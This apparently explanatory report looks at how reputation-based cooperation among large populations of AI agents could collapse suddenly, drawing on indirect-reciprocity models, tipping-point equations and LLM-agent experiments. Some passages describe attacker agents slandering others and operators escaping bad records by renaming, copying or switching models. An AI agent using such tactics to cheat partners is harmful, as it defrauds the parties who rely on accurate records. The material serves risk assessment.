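# How reputation-based cooperation among large populations of AI agents can suddenly collapse

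## What reputation-based cooperation is and what counts as a sudden collapse

In reputation-based cooperation, parties who may never meet again cooperate because each one's conduct affects how others treat it later. A reputation is whatever others believe or record about a party's past conduct and use when deciding how to act. Internet commerce relies heavily on reputation. Buyers respond to sellers' reputations, as *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* points out, so a seller who cheats one customer can expect to lose others. The same arrangement could govern AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction. When such agents trade or share work with strangers, a record of past dealings is one of the few things that can give them a reason to be honest. In some mathematical models, this kind of cooperation breaks down abruptly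 after a long period with few apparent problems.

### The donation game

Researchers usually study the problem through the donation game. Two members of a population meet at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give up 1 point to give the recipient 3, or it can refuse, which leaves both scores unchanged. Other numbers work too, as long as the recipient gains more than the donor loses. If the game happens only once, the donor does better by refusing, as *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) explains. But if everyone refuses, no one gains anything, whereas if everyone helps, each member gains a net 2 points for every time it gives once and receives once.

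Reputation can make helping the better choice. Suppose a refusal marks the donor as bad, and the mark halves its chance of receiving help the next time it needs some. Refusing now saves the donor 1 but loses it 1.5 on average, so it does better by helping. This holds as long as a bad mark loses the donor, on average, more than a third of one future donation. An agent that is about to leave the market for good, or that can return under a new name, has much less to lose.

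Reputation-based cooperation is called indirect reciprocity, in which those who help others later receive help from third parties. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, summarise it as "I help you and somebody else helps me". In direct reciprocity, by contrast, the recipient returns the favour. For example, someone who lends tools to some neighbours benefits from indirect reciprocity when other neighbours lend to them. Nowak and Sigmund had already argued, in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), that natural selection can favour such helpers even if the same two individuals never meet again.

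### Judging rules and who applies them

A judging rule, or "social norm" in the literature, turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. The simplest, image scoring, marks everyone who helps as good and everyone who refuses as bad. Under this rule, refusing to help a known cheat damages the refuser's own reputation, so nobody has a reason to withhold help from cheats (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*). Richer rules therefore also consider the recipient's reputation, just as most people judge a shopkeeper who turns away a known shoplifter differently from one who turns away an ordinary customer. One such rule, stern judging, approves of refusing a bad recipient and disapproves of helping one. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched through all rules that use the action and the reputations of both parties,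 and found eight, called the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation when information is public and reliable.

Under public assessment, all agents share one verdict on each agent. Under private assessment, each agent forms its own verdicts, which can differ from those of others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how one such disagreement can lead to another. Suppose agent A considers agent C bad, while agent B considers C good. If agent D refuses to help C, A sees the refusal as justified and B does not, so A and B now disagree about D too. Schmid and colleagues note that such disagreements can split a population into camps that regard each other as bad, even though all agents apply the same rule.

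Many of these troubles start with mistakes. The mistake that matters most for what follows is the false-bad error, in which a good action is wrongly recorded as bad, such as when a parcel arrives on time but is logged as missing. The symbol μ denotes the rate of this error, so at μ = 5%, one good action in twenty is recorded as bad.

### Tipping points, bistability and hysteresis

A cascade is a chain in which one agent's fall causes others to fall, as when a bankrupt builder leaves its suppliers unpaid and some of them go bankrupt too. A run is a rush to cut ties because others are cutting theirs, or because people expect them to. The usual example is savers queueing outside a bank.

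A tipping point is a level beyond which a population moves by itself towards collapse instead of recovering. Bistability means that the same conditions can support two stable states, here one cooperative and one not, and the population tends to stay in whichever it is in. Hysteresis means that restoring the earlier conditions after a collapse does not restore the earlier state, much as a shop that closed when its rent doubled will not reopen merely because the rent comes down.

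All three appear in a model by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. Their agents meet in groups, mostly of three, and each decides whether to pay into a common pool that grows and is then split equally. One of the strictest rules they study works roughly as follows. A good agent stays good by contributing when both partners are good and holding back otherwise. A bad agent can regain its standing only by contributing in a group where both partners are good. Setting every error except the false-bad error to zero makes their equations simple enough to solve by hand. Let h be the share of agents with good reputations. Good agents keep their standing, bad ones recover with probability h² (the chance that both partners are good), and a fraction μ of all these good verdicts goes wrong. The population is in balance when

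h = (1 − μ) × [h + (1 − h)h²].

One solution is h = 0, where everybody is bad. Any other solution must satisfy h(1 − h) = μ/(1 − μ), which gives two values of h when μ is below 20%. The higher value is a stable level, and the lower one is the tipping point.

| False-bad error rate μ | Stable share of good reputations | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 6% |
| 10% | 87% | 13% |
| 15% | 77% | 23% |
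| 19% | 62% | 38% |
| above 20% | 0% | none: every starting point leads to collapse |

As the error rate μ rises, the stable share of good agents falls gradually and the tipping point rises until the two meet. Around that point, an increase of one or two percentage points in μ takes the population from more than half good to none. Lowering μ back to 5% does not help, because a bad agent needs two good partners to regain good standing and none are left. Something from outside would first have to raise the good share above 6%.

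Most judging rules do not behave like this. Of the 128 combinations of rule and behaviour that Wei and colleagues found to hold up best against free riders in groups of three, only 12 are bistable. The trap also disappeared unless false-bad errors were much more common than undeserved good marks, since a few of those good marks let a fallen population recover. In the standard model, where agents meet in pairs, *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) proves that reputations settle at a single level for five common judging rules, whether assessment is public or private. An assessor therefore needs evidence that the rule in use is bistable.

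These results assume that only reputations change, but agents' behaviour can change too. In the group game of Wei and colleagues, a population in which everyone always refuses to help is stable under every judging rule, because a lone helper would give up more than it got back. So even a rule with a single reputation level leaves a second, uncooperative state that the population could fall into if enough agents changed strategy. Models usually assume that strategies change much more slowly than reputations, which is reasonable for animals but perhaps less so for software that an operator can reconfigure overnight.

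### Three events that look alike from outside

If the share of encounters in which one agent helps another has dropped from 90% to 20% in a market of 10,000 agents, the drop could have happened in at least three different ways, which call for different responses.

The first possibility is a slow decline. A steady pressure, such as a growing number of cheats or a gradually worsening record system, reduces cooperation a little each week, in proportion to the pressure. A fishing story in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) would fit. A hundred boats hear a warning that whales are near. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and come home with a catch, which raises the question of how many will turn back next time. If the pressure eases, a slow decline stops and may reverse.

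The lower end of the table shows a sudden collapse from a small disturbance. The disturbance, perhaps a handful of wrongful bad marks, hits a population close to its tipping point. The population would have recovered from it a month earlier, but now each loss of cooperation causes further loss. Below, "sudden collapse" means a self-reinforcing decline of this kind, which is out of proportion to its trigger and continues after the trigger has gone.

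A single large shock can also make cooperation fail. A platform might lose its ratings database, or a faulty update might make every agent built on one model refuse to cooperate at the same time. The agents in the second case have a common exposure, a weakness that makes them fail together without affecting one another. Cooperation drops as steeply as in a sudden collapse, but the cause is as large as the effect, and repairing the database or withdrawing the update may be enough to restore cooperation.

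Real cases can combine these. In the table, a slow rise in errors brings the population to its tipping point before any dramatic change, and a large shock can push a healthy population past that point, after which fixing the original fault is no longer enough. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) similarly distinguishes risks that strike suddenly, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run power grid, from slow, large-scale erosion, such as the growth of political polarisation on social media. That distinction is based on speed, but whether the fall sustains itself matters at least as much for deciding what to do.

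### Why the question arises for AI agents

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar writes that AI agents already book travel, compare prices, negotiate and buy things for people, but that nobody has a reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent in a transaction. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, which has an interest in promoting standards as the answer. Even so, reputation would have to fill the gap he describes.

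*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable, meaning that trouble on one side can spread to the other. Tomašev and colleagues expect an accidental and highly permeable economy to emerge unless people make a deliberate effort to prevent it. In one of their examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. They bid against each other until one gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency made for agents. Such systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible.

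Tomašev and colleagues consider a robust reputation system critical for avoiding common market failures, because it would make the long-term value of good standing outweigh the quick gain from a deceitful deal. They suggest building it from verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that show any tampering. For example, a marketplace signs a statement that a seller's agent has completed a transaction, the seller's agent keeps it, and a future buyer's agent checks the signature. The buyer's agent will rely on the credential only if it trusts the marketplace. The scheme therefore falls between public and private assessment, because everyone can read the same credentials but two agents that trust different issuers can still reach opposite verdicts. Tomašev and colleagues propose this system but do not test how it behaves under errors.

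*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists seven risk factors, two of which bear directly on collapse. The first is network effects, where small changes in the agents or their connections lead to dramatic changes in the whole group. Networks of AI agents may be much larger than human ones because software is easy to copy. They may also be faster, and more densely connected because each agent can deal with many kinds of partner. Errors can build up as information passes through a network. In a small experiment, the team had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles, then used the rewritten versions to answer factual questions about the originals. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Judgments of an agent's conduct could degrade in the same way as they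 pass between many agents, though the experiment did not test that. The team also warns that many agents may run on a few underlying models and would then share the same flaws.

The other relevant factor Hammond and colleagues describe is destabilising dynamics, which arise when agents keep adapting to one another. In a feedback loop, each agent's reaction becomes the input for the next. In a phase transition, a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, abruptly alters how the whole system behaves. Their main real-world example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on such dynamics has used small, abstract games and simple AI systems.

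Their report presents reputation mainly as a remedy, because giving every agent a unique identifier would let others keep a record of its conduct and make trust easier to establish. Tomašev and colleagues treat reputation in much the same way. Neither work examines in detail how a reputation system might suddenly collapse, which is the subject of the models of indirect reciprocity.

### What anyone has observed so far

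Collapses of reputation-based cooperation are well documented in models and simulations. Besides the tipping points of Wei and colleagues, Schmid and colleagues simulated private, error-prone judgement and found that under one of the leading eight rules, with reputations limited to good or bad, the population ended up judging everyone as bad. Laboratory experiments, some with AI agents, have also produced breakdowns. There is no documented case of reputation-based cooperation collapsing in a deployed population of AI agents. A brief and far from exhaustive search of recent news, up to early December 2026, found none either. The flash crash is probably the closest real event, though there the disruption spread from one program to the next through prices.

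This absence is weak evidence of safety, because few deployed populations seem to have much reputation-based cooperation to lose. Bariach and Law write that agents do not yet have the "social fabric" of norms, reputation and law that restrains people, which is slightly too strong because records of agents' conduct do exist. ASPERN, a website that tracks agent activity on public blockchains, counted about 2.36 million agent registrations under a standard called ERC-8004 at the start of December 2026, and 911,582 ratings of agents. But ten addresses had written 34% of those ratings, and 92% of the 236,802 rated agents had exactly one rater. Only 279 of the 2,088 agent hosts that the site probed on 30 November responded successfully. ASPERN is not an established source, and its figures are best read as rough. If they are roughly right, one rater's mistake could often determine an agent's entire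 reputation, and probably few agents rely on these ratings when choosing whom to deal with.

Darius and colleagues write that research into the systemic risks of interacting AI is only beginning, and their own study uses invented scenarios. Anyone assessing these risks today therefore has to rely on theory developed for people, animals and banks, and check at each step whether anyone has tested it on AI agents.

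The assessor first checks that reputation is what keeps the agents cooperating, because otherwise the remaining steps do not apply. The assessor then identifies the tipping point of the judging rule and traces how verdicts reach the agents. The next step is to stress-test the network using models of bank contagion and of runs, and to use experiments to see how strongly real AI agents react to one another. After that, the assessor can choose warning signals and plan for prevention and recovery. One such signal is critical slowing down, in which recovery from small disturbances takes longer as some kinds of tipping point approach.

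## Checking whether reputation is what keeps the agents cooperating

Agents can cooperate for reasons unrelated to reputation. Developers train many models to be helpful, and agents that keep meeting the same partners have a direct reason to treat them well. If such reasons explain the cooperation in a population, its reputation system could fail without reducing cooperation much.

### Hiding and scrambling reputations

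An assessor can test whether reputation matters by running the same agents on the same task under three conditions. In the visible condition, agents see their partners' reputations. In the hidden condition, they see none. In the scrambled condition, an agent that looks up its partner receives the reputation of some other agent, drawn at random each time. Scrambling doesn't change the instructions or the overall mix of good and bad reputations. But the reputation an agent sees is now unrelated to its partner, and agents with bad reputations are no longer treated worse because of them.

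Suppose that agents cooperate in 90% of encounters when reputations are visible. The other two conditions then help to explain why.

| Cooperation when hidden | Cooperation when scrambled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | About 90% | Something other than reputation sustains cooperation |
| Much lower | Much lower | Agents cooperate because accurate records reward it |
| Much lower | About 90% | Seeing scores, or hearing that others are watching, is enough |
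| About 90% | Much lower | Agents cooperate by default but punish bad records, so false records could still do damage |

If cooperation stays near 90% throughout, a collapse of reputations is not the risk, and the assessor can check for other dangers, such as a faulty update.

The scrambled runs must last long enough for agents to notice that cheating no longer has consequences, and agents with no memory of earlier rounds may never notice. Agents should also be unable to recognise past partners in any condition, because otherwise direct reciprocity could sustain cooperation when reputation disappears. Testing copies of the agents in a simulated market is safer than testing in a live one, where hiding reputations could itself cause a collapse. Hiding them in a random 1% of live encounters is less dangerous but also less informative, because it shows how agents treat partners whose records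 they cannot see while every agent still has a reputation to protect in the other 99%.

### What happens when experimenters remove reputation

Several teams have compared visible and hidden reputations among agents built on language models, though none reports a fully scrambled condition among its main results. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran populations of 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They instructed ten agents to be self-interested and ten to be altruistic. In their reputation system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short description of the partners it meets, scores them, passes on gossip and decides whom to stay in contact with.

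In one scenario the agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. By the last five rounds, agents with RepuNet cooperated 93% of the time and agents without it 9%. Half of the agents had altruistic instructions, so without RepuNet most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating too. The gap was similar in a voluntary energy-saving programme (85% against 19%) and in an investment game where agents could break their promises (98% against 17%). Two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both cooperated 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with RepuNet, and 10% and 25% without it.

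The team then removed gossip and reputations separately. Without gossip, cooperation fell by only two to four percentage points. Without reputations but with gossip, it fell to 46%, 29% and 26% in the three scenarios. The 26% average had a spread of 34 points either way across five runs, so some runs may have stayed fairly cooperative while others collapsed. An assessor should look at each run separately, because when a population has two stable states, the average can easily fall between them.

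RepuNet's prompts also instruct agents to judge themselves and others on traits that include an "inclination to help and cooperate with others". Switching RepuNet off therefore removes both this reminder to cooperate and the information about partners, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered more. A scrambled condition could show this because it would keep the reminder.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The agents played the donation game with partners they would never meet again. After each round, the recipient could publish a comment on the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and all agents could read it. The team ran each of eight models five times with these comments and five times without.

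| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

For most of these models, nearly all cooperation depended on gossip. GPT-4o mini is a partial exception, since about a third of its cooperation would have continued without the gossip system.

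The incentive behind these results is easy to calculate. Suppose that helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b, that agents alternate between the two roles, and that each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. Everyone helps except when the recipient has a report of refusing against it. A donor that always helps can then expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

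while a donor that refuses gets nothing from then on. Helping is at least as good as refusing when γ is at least c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, this means that the next round must count for at least a third as much as the present one.

If the agents know which round is the last, none of them has a reason to help in that round. A good reputation is then worthless in the round before, and so on back to the start. Reasoning models mostly refused to help in such games even with gossip, but some chat models kept helping. In games without a known end, cooperation generally fell when Zhu and colleagues made future payoffs count for less, especially among reasoning models. The assessor could therefore also test the agents after telling them that all records will soon be wiped. Cooperation should fall if it depends on reputation, but not if it comes from a trained habit of helpfulness.

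Zhu and colleagues also ran a test similar to scrambling, in which they replaced the comments with a 0 or a 1 and did not tell the agents which was good. Cooperation dropped sharply. Even after the team explained the code, several models still did worse than with comments. In another variation, two attackers always refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked what they read against their own experience. So a moderate amount of false information did not destroy cooperation in these populations.

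### A weaker effect in a broader comparison

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results much less favourable to reputation. It tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each agent was told to maximise its own points and met randomly chosen partners. Before each round, it saw what it and its partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also showed what the partners from those rounds had done before, and what their partners had done.

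The team used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the trust game, one player invests and the other can keep the proceeds. In the public goods game, three players can pay into a shared pool. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price between $2 and $5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0% is what players earn when everyone defects and 100% is what they earn when everyone cooperates fully.

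| Game | No record | Partner's record | Fuller record | Same partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| Trust game | 9% | 67% | 43% | 89% |
| Public goods game | 3% | 17% | 10% | 33% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 4% | 2% | 36% |
| Average | 7% | 32% | 23% | 59% |

Reputation helped in three games, but always less than repeated dealings with the same partner. (Contracts and mediators, covered in the discussion of prevention, did better still on average.) It did not help at all in the traveller's dilemma. An assessor would therefore conclude that reputation mattered a great deal if they tested these agents on the trust game, but not if they used the traveller's dilemma, so the test has to use the task that the agents will perform.

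The agents did pay attention to the records. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet, so a good record brought little reward. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, raising the chance of a further round from 70% to 90% reduced earnings from 54% to 32% of the possible gain, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, as it did for Zhu and colleagues. Some of the cooperation that Tewolde and colleagues observed in the reputation condition probably had a cause other than reputation.

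### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Ren and colleagues report that reputation prevents collapse, while Tewolde and colleagues find that it recovers less than a third of the possible gains. Without reputation, agents hardly cooperated in either study's prisoner's dilemma, so the results differ in how much reputation helped.

The incentive to defect is unlikely to explain why reputation did worse in the other experiment than in that of Ren and colleagues. In Ren and colleagues' game, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5. The corresponding payoffs in the other experiment are 2, 1 and 3. In both games, cheating a cooperative partner adds as much to a player's payoff as mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection (2 points in the first, 1 in the second). The threat of punishment should also have been enough to deter defection in the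 other experiment. A defector there gains 1 point immediately. Each further round has an 80% chance of being played, so if its partners in the next three rounds defect in return, it loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points.

Partner choice is a more plausible explanation. Agents using RepuNet could cut ties with defectors, and the cooperative ones gradually formed clusters that isolated the defectors. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so an agent could punish a defector only by defecting too. The punisher's own record then showed a defection, which is the weakness of image scoring described earlier. The fuller record should have helped agents recognise justified punishment, yet they cooperated less when they had it.

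The starting conditions differed too. Each RepuNet population included ten altruists, so there was some early cooperation for the reputation system to reward. In the other experiment, every agent pursued its own points, and all models except the two Gemini versions defected in at least half of their first-round decisions in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Many agents therefore had bad records from the start. That experiment's populations also mixed models of varying ability, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions.

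However, the agents of Zhu and colleagues had neither altruistic companions nor a choice of partners, and they still cooperated between 60% and 100% of the time. Like the RepuNet agents, they read judgments in ordinary language, and their prompts drew attention to the consequences of a bad reputation. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents a list of moves and points to interpret for themselves. The poor results with bare 0s and 1s also suggest that the form of a record matters. This is still a guess, because no experiment has varied the record, the instructions and the choice of partners one at a time.

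### Reacting to other agents' records and protecting one's own

Reputation can sustain cooperation only if agents treat partners according to their records and act to protect their own. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, measured these two tendencies separately in five small open models. In each trial, a model played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score between −5 and 5. The researchers made up the score and a short history to match. In half of the prompts, they told the model that its choice would go on its own public record, and in the other half, they told it that the choice would remain anonymous.

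The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For the two instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, the difference was 37 points. Recording the choice raised cooperation much less, by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 among the others. The models thus responded more to a stranger's record than to the risk of damaging their own. In a population of such agents, a false-bad error would deprive its victim of a lot of help, while the threat of a bad mark would do little to deter cheating.

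That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The models played single rounds against invented opponents, so a good record never benefited them, and they might have learned to value one in a longer game. The experiment also had no population, so it can't establish what sustains cooperation in one. When the prompt included no score, the reasoning models still cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%, so the baseline can vary considerably.

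Jung and colleagues also found that a small change in wording can have a large effect. In a separate test with repeated rounds against the same opponent, they added one sentence to the prompt, warning that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total score. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B had cooperated 53 points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, and the added sentence raised that difference to 80 points. An assessor should therefore run the test with the deployed agents' exact prompts and repeat it when the operators change them.

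### Whether AI agents have an identity that reputation can attach to

One objection to the whole approach is that reputation depends on properties that AI agents may lack, above all a lasting identity. If a person cheats today, others can refuse to help that same person next month. By then, an AI agent may have a new name, run on another model, or exist as a thousand copies. Its past conduct would then be a poor guide to its future conduct, and no particular agent would face the threat of losing help.

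The best reply is that reputation can work without a lasting mind if something persists long enough to carry a record, and if someone who loses out when the record is bad can change the agent's behaviour. Companies have reputations even though their staff come and go, because the owners lose money when customers leave and can replace the managers. An AI agent's operator could play the same role as the owners. The experiments provide some support for this. A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless the prompt supplies one, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode went from never cooperating to always cooperating when the prompt included gossip. A written history and an instruction to care about future points were enough to produce this cooperation.

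This reply works only where names and records are hard to discard, and the experiments took that for granted. Their agents kept the same name and model throughout a run. In a real market, three kinds of change could weaken the link between an agent and its record:

- **Renaming.** In the donation game from the previous section, refusing to help saves 1 point. Cheating therefore pays whenever a new name, including any distrust that newcomers face, costs less than 1 point. The agents of Tewolde and colleagues were, if anything, kinder to partners without a history. But such partners appeared only in the first round, when nobody had a history, so established agents might still be wary of a newcomer.
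- **Copying.** If 100 equally active copies share one record, a single copy that always cheats lowers their joint rate of good conduct by only one percentage point. If each copy starts with its own duplicate of a good record, an operator can earn trust with one careful agent and then spend it a hundred times over.
- **Switching models.** The name and the record stay the same while the behaviour changes. With identical rules and gossip, cooperation in the experiment of Zhu and colleagues ranged from 60% to 100% depending on the model, so a record that an agent earned on one model may be a poor guide to how it behaves on another.

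An assessor can include these changes in the test, for example by giving some of the known cheats new names and measuring how quickly other agents stop helping them. If the renamed cheats do as well as honest agents for most of the run, a bad reputation does too little harm to deter anyone. Cooperation in that population probably has some other basis, or will not last once operators discover that renaming works. The assessor can also count how many agents have kept the same operator, name and model for as long as their records go back.

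### From twenty agents to thousands

Small experiments can show that a given model responds to reputation, and that cooperation among a few such agents fails without it. They can also provide realistic response rates for larger simulations. They show much less about how a population of thousands would behave.

A group of 20 agents has only 190 pairs, so over a long run each agent can meet most of the others and form its own opinion of them. With 10,000 agents there are about 50 million pairs, and nearly every encounter is with a stranger. Communication is also easier in a small group. Zhu and colleagues let every agent read every public comment, each of which could be almost 150 words long. With 10,000 agents, a single round would produce 5,000 comments and up to 750,000 words. Some other system would have to select or summarise them, and its mistakes would affect every agent that relied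 on it.

Chance also matters more in small groups. Suppose each of 20 agents does one good deed per round, and 5% of good deeds are wrongly recorded as bad. In about one round in 13, at least three agents, or 15% of the population, will receive a wrongful bad mark. Among 10,000 agents with the same error rate, the share will almost always be between 4% and 6% if the errors are independent. A small population can therefore collapse through bad luck in conditions where a large one would survive. But a small population can't contain a long cascade, in which trouble passes through many agents that have never met.

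The experiments were also short. In Zhu and colleagues' main donation game, each agent made only about four decisions as a donor, too few for errors to build up slowly or for operators to change their agents in response to what they see. All the models are now outdated, so their response rates may not apply to the agents in use today.

A sensible compromise is to repeat the visible, hidden and scrambled conditions with 20, 200 and 2,000 agents, keeping the number of encounters per agent the same. If reputation makes about as much difference at each size, it is more reasonable to expect it to matter in a population of 10,000 too. If the difference shrinks as the population grows, cooperation in large populations may depend less on reputation than the small experiments suggested, or the reputation system may not be getting useful information to agents that have never met.

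## Finding the tipping point of the judging rule

Once a test has shown that reputation sustains cooperation, the assessor needs to know whether the judging rule has a tipping point and how far the population is from it. The answer depends mainly on whether agents meet in pairs or in larger groups, and on how an agent with a bad reputation can regain a good one.

### Image scoring and the leading eight

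Under image scoring, even a justified refusal earns a bad mark, so errors build up. Suppose every agent helps partners with good reputations and refuses all others. An agent then gets a good mark only if its partner has a good reputation and the record is accurate. If 5% of helpful acts are wrongly recorded as bad, the share of good reputations shrinks by 5% each round and halves about every 14 rounds. The decline is slow and has no tipping point, but it never stops by itself. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) found that once errors occur, image scoring cannot sustain cooperation but "standing" can, because an agent that justifiably refuses a bad partner keeps its reputation.

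Rules of this second kind depend on the recipient's reputation, and some also depend on the donor's. Since each party can be good or bad, there are four possible situations. In each, the rule assigns a good or bad reputation for helping and a good or bad reputation for refusing, which makes 256 possible rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa combined each rule with the 16 ways a donor could behave, and found the leading eight among the 4,096 combinations. The table is based on a summary in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* by Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025).

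| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Verdict if it helps | Verdict if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Each of the three verdicts that vary can be good or bad, which gives eight rules. Under the simple standing rule, helping always earns a good mark, and so does refusing to help a bad recipient. Stern judging is the same except that helping a bad recipient earns a bad mark. All eight rules let a bad agent regain its good standing by helping a good agent.

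Even under these rules, helping stops being worthwhile if the records are too inaccurate. Glynatsi and her co-authors assume that undeserved good marks and undeserved bad marks are equally common. If the rate of each is m, helping a good recipient earns a good mark with probability 1 − m, and refusing earns one with probability m. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good mark by 1 − 2m. Under simple standing and stern judging, a good mark is worth one donation, b, because the next assessment replaces it. Helping at a cost of c pays only if

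(1 − 2m) × b > c.

When a donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 3, this condition holds as long as m is below one third. If the recipient gains only 1.25 points, the limit falls to 10%. Above the limit, agents do better by never helping, so cooperation can break down as they or their operators discover this. The assessor should check this condition even when reputations look stable.

### Why pairs settle at a single level

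In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa showed that when agents meet in pairs and share their verdicts, the fraction of good reputations always settles at the same level, wherever it starts. Suppose almost every agent is bad. Under any of the leading eight, a good agent keeps its standing when it refuses to help a bad partner. In an average round, one bad agent also gets the chance to help this good agent, does so, and becomes good. Each good agent therefore turns into nearly two, so good reputations spread even from a very low start.

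The general proof also covers rules outside the leading eight. An agent's next reputation depends on its own current reputation and its partner's, so the equation for the change in the good share h has no term higher than h². As Glynatsi and colleagues explain, errors make the good share rise when everyone is bad and fall when everyone is good. The change is therefore positive at h = 0 and negative at h = 1, and a quadratic curve can cross zero only once between those points. The population settles at that crossing, which can be low, such as 50% under image scoring when both errors are equally common and agents help only good partners.

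Changing who is judged does not alter this result. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, also updated the recipient's reputation after some encounters and still found a single level. (Judging recipients may have advantages of its own: Kobe University (2026) reports a search of over a million combinations of rules in which all 61 that were both highly cooperative and stable did so.)

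Cooperation can still collapse in this model, but only because agents change their strategies. Under a "forgiving" rule, a bad agent regains its good standing when a good agent refuses to help it. This repairs the damage from mistakes, but it also restores the reputation of agents that always cheat. If a fraction q of reputation updates concerns donors and the rest concern recipients, such a rule keeps out cheats only when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is greater than about 1/q. For a donation that costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 3, more than about a third of updates must concern donors.

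### "All good, help; one bad, halt"

Many tasks involve more than two agents, such as when several pay for a shared dataset. In the group game of Wei and colleagues, an agent has two partners, so its next reputation depends on three current reputations and the equation can contain h³. A cubic curve can cross zero three times, in which case the outer two crossings are stable levels and the middle one is a tipping point.

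Wei and colleagues examined all 262,144 combinations of rule and behaviour for groups of three. They counted a combination as stable if an agent that behaved differently would always earn less. Fewer combinations were both stable and cooperative when the common pool grew less before the agents shared it. With all error rates at 2%, there were 656 when the pool doubled, 250 when it grew by half and 128 when it grew by only 10%. The team calls these last combinations the "successful 128", and they achieved over 90% of the possible gains from cooperation.

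All 128 rules follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". An agent should contribute when both partners are good. A good agent should hold back if exactly one partner is bad, and should keep its good reputation for doing so. The principle fixes five of the twelve verdicts in a rule. Each of the other seven can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules, each with one matching way to behave.

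To deter cheating, agents must hold back when just one of their two partners is bad. A lone cheat in a healthy population nearly always has two good partners, each of which sees one good partner and one bad one. If they contribute anyway, the cheat gains every time. Groups with two bad members are so rare in a healthy population that the rule for them hardly affects whether cheating is advantageous. In groups of four, 2,048 combinations followed the same principle.

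Other ways of judging groups can give different results. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, assigns each group a single reputation and reports that changing the standard for a good group can destabilise reputations under the leading eight. An assessor therefore cannot assume a rule that works well in pairs will also work for teams.

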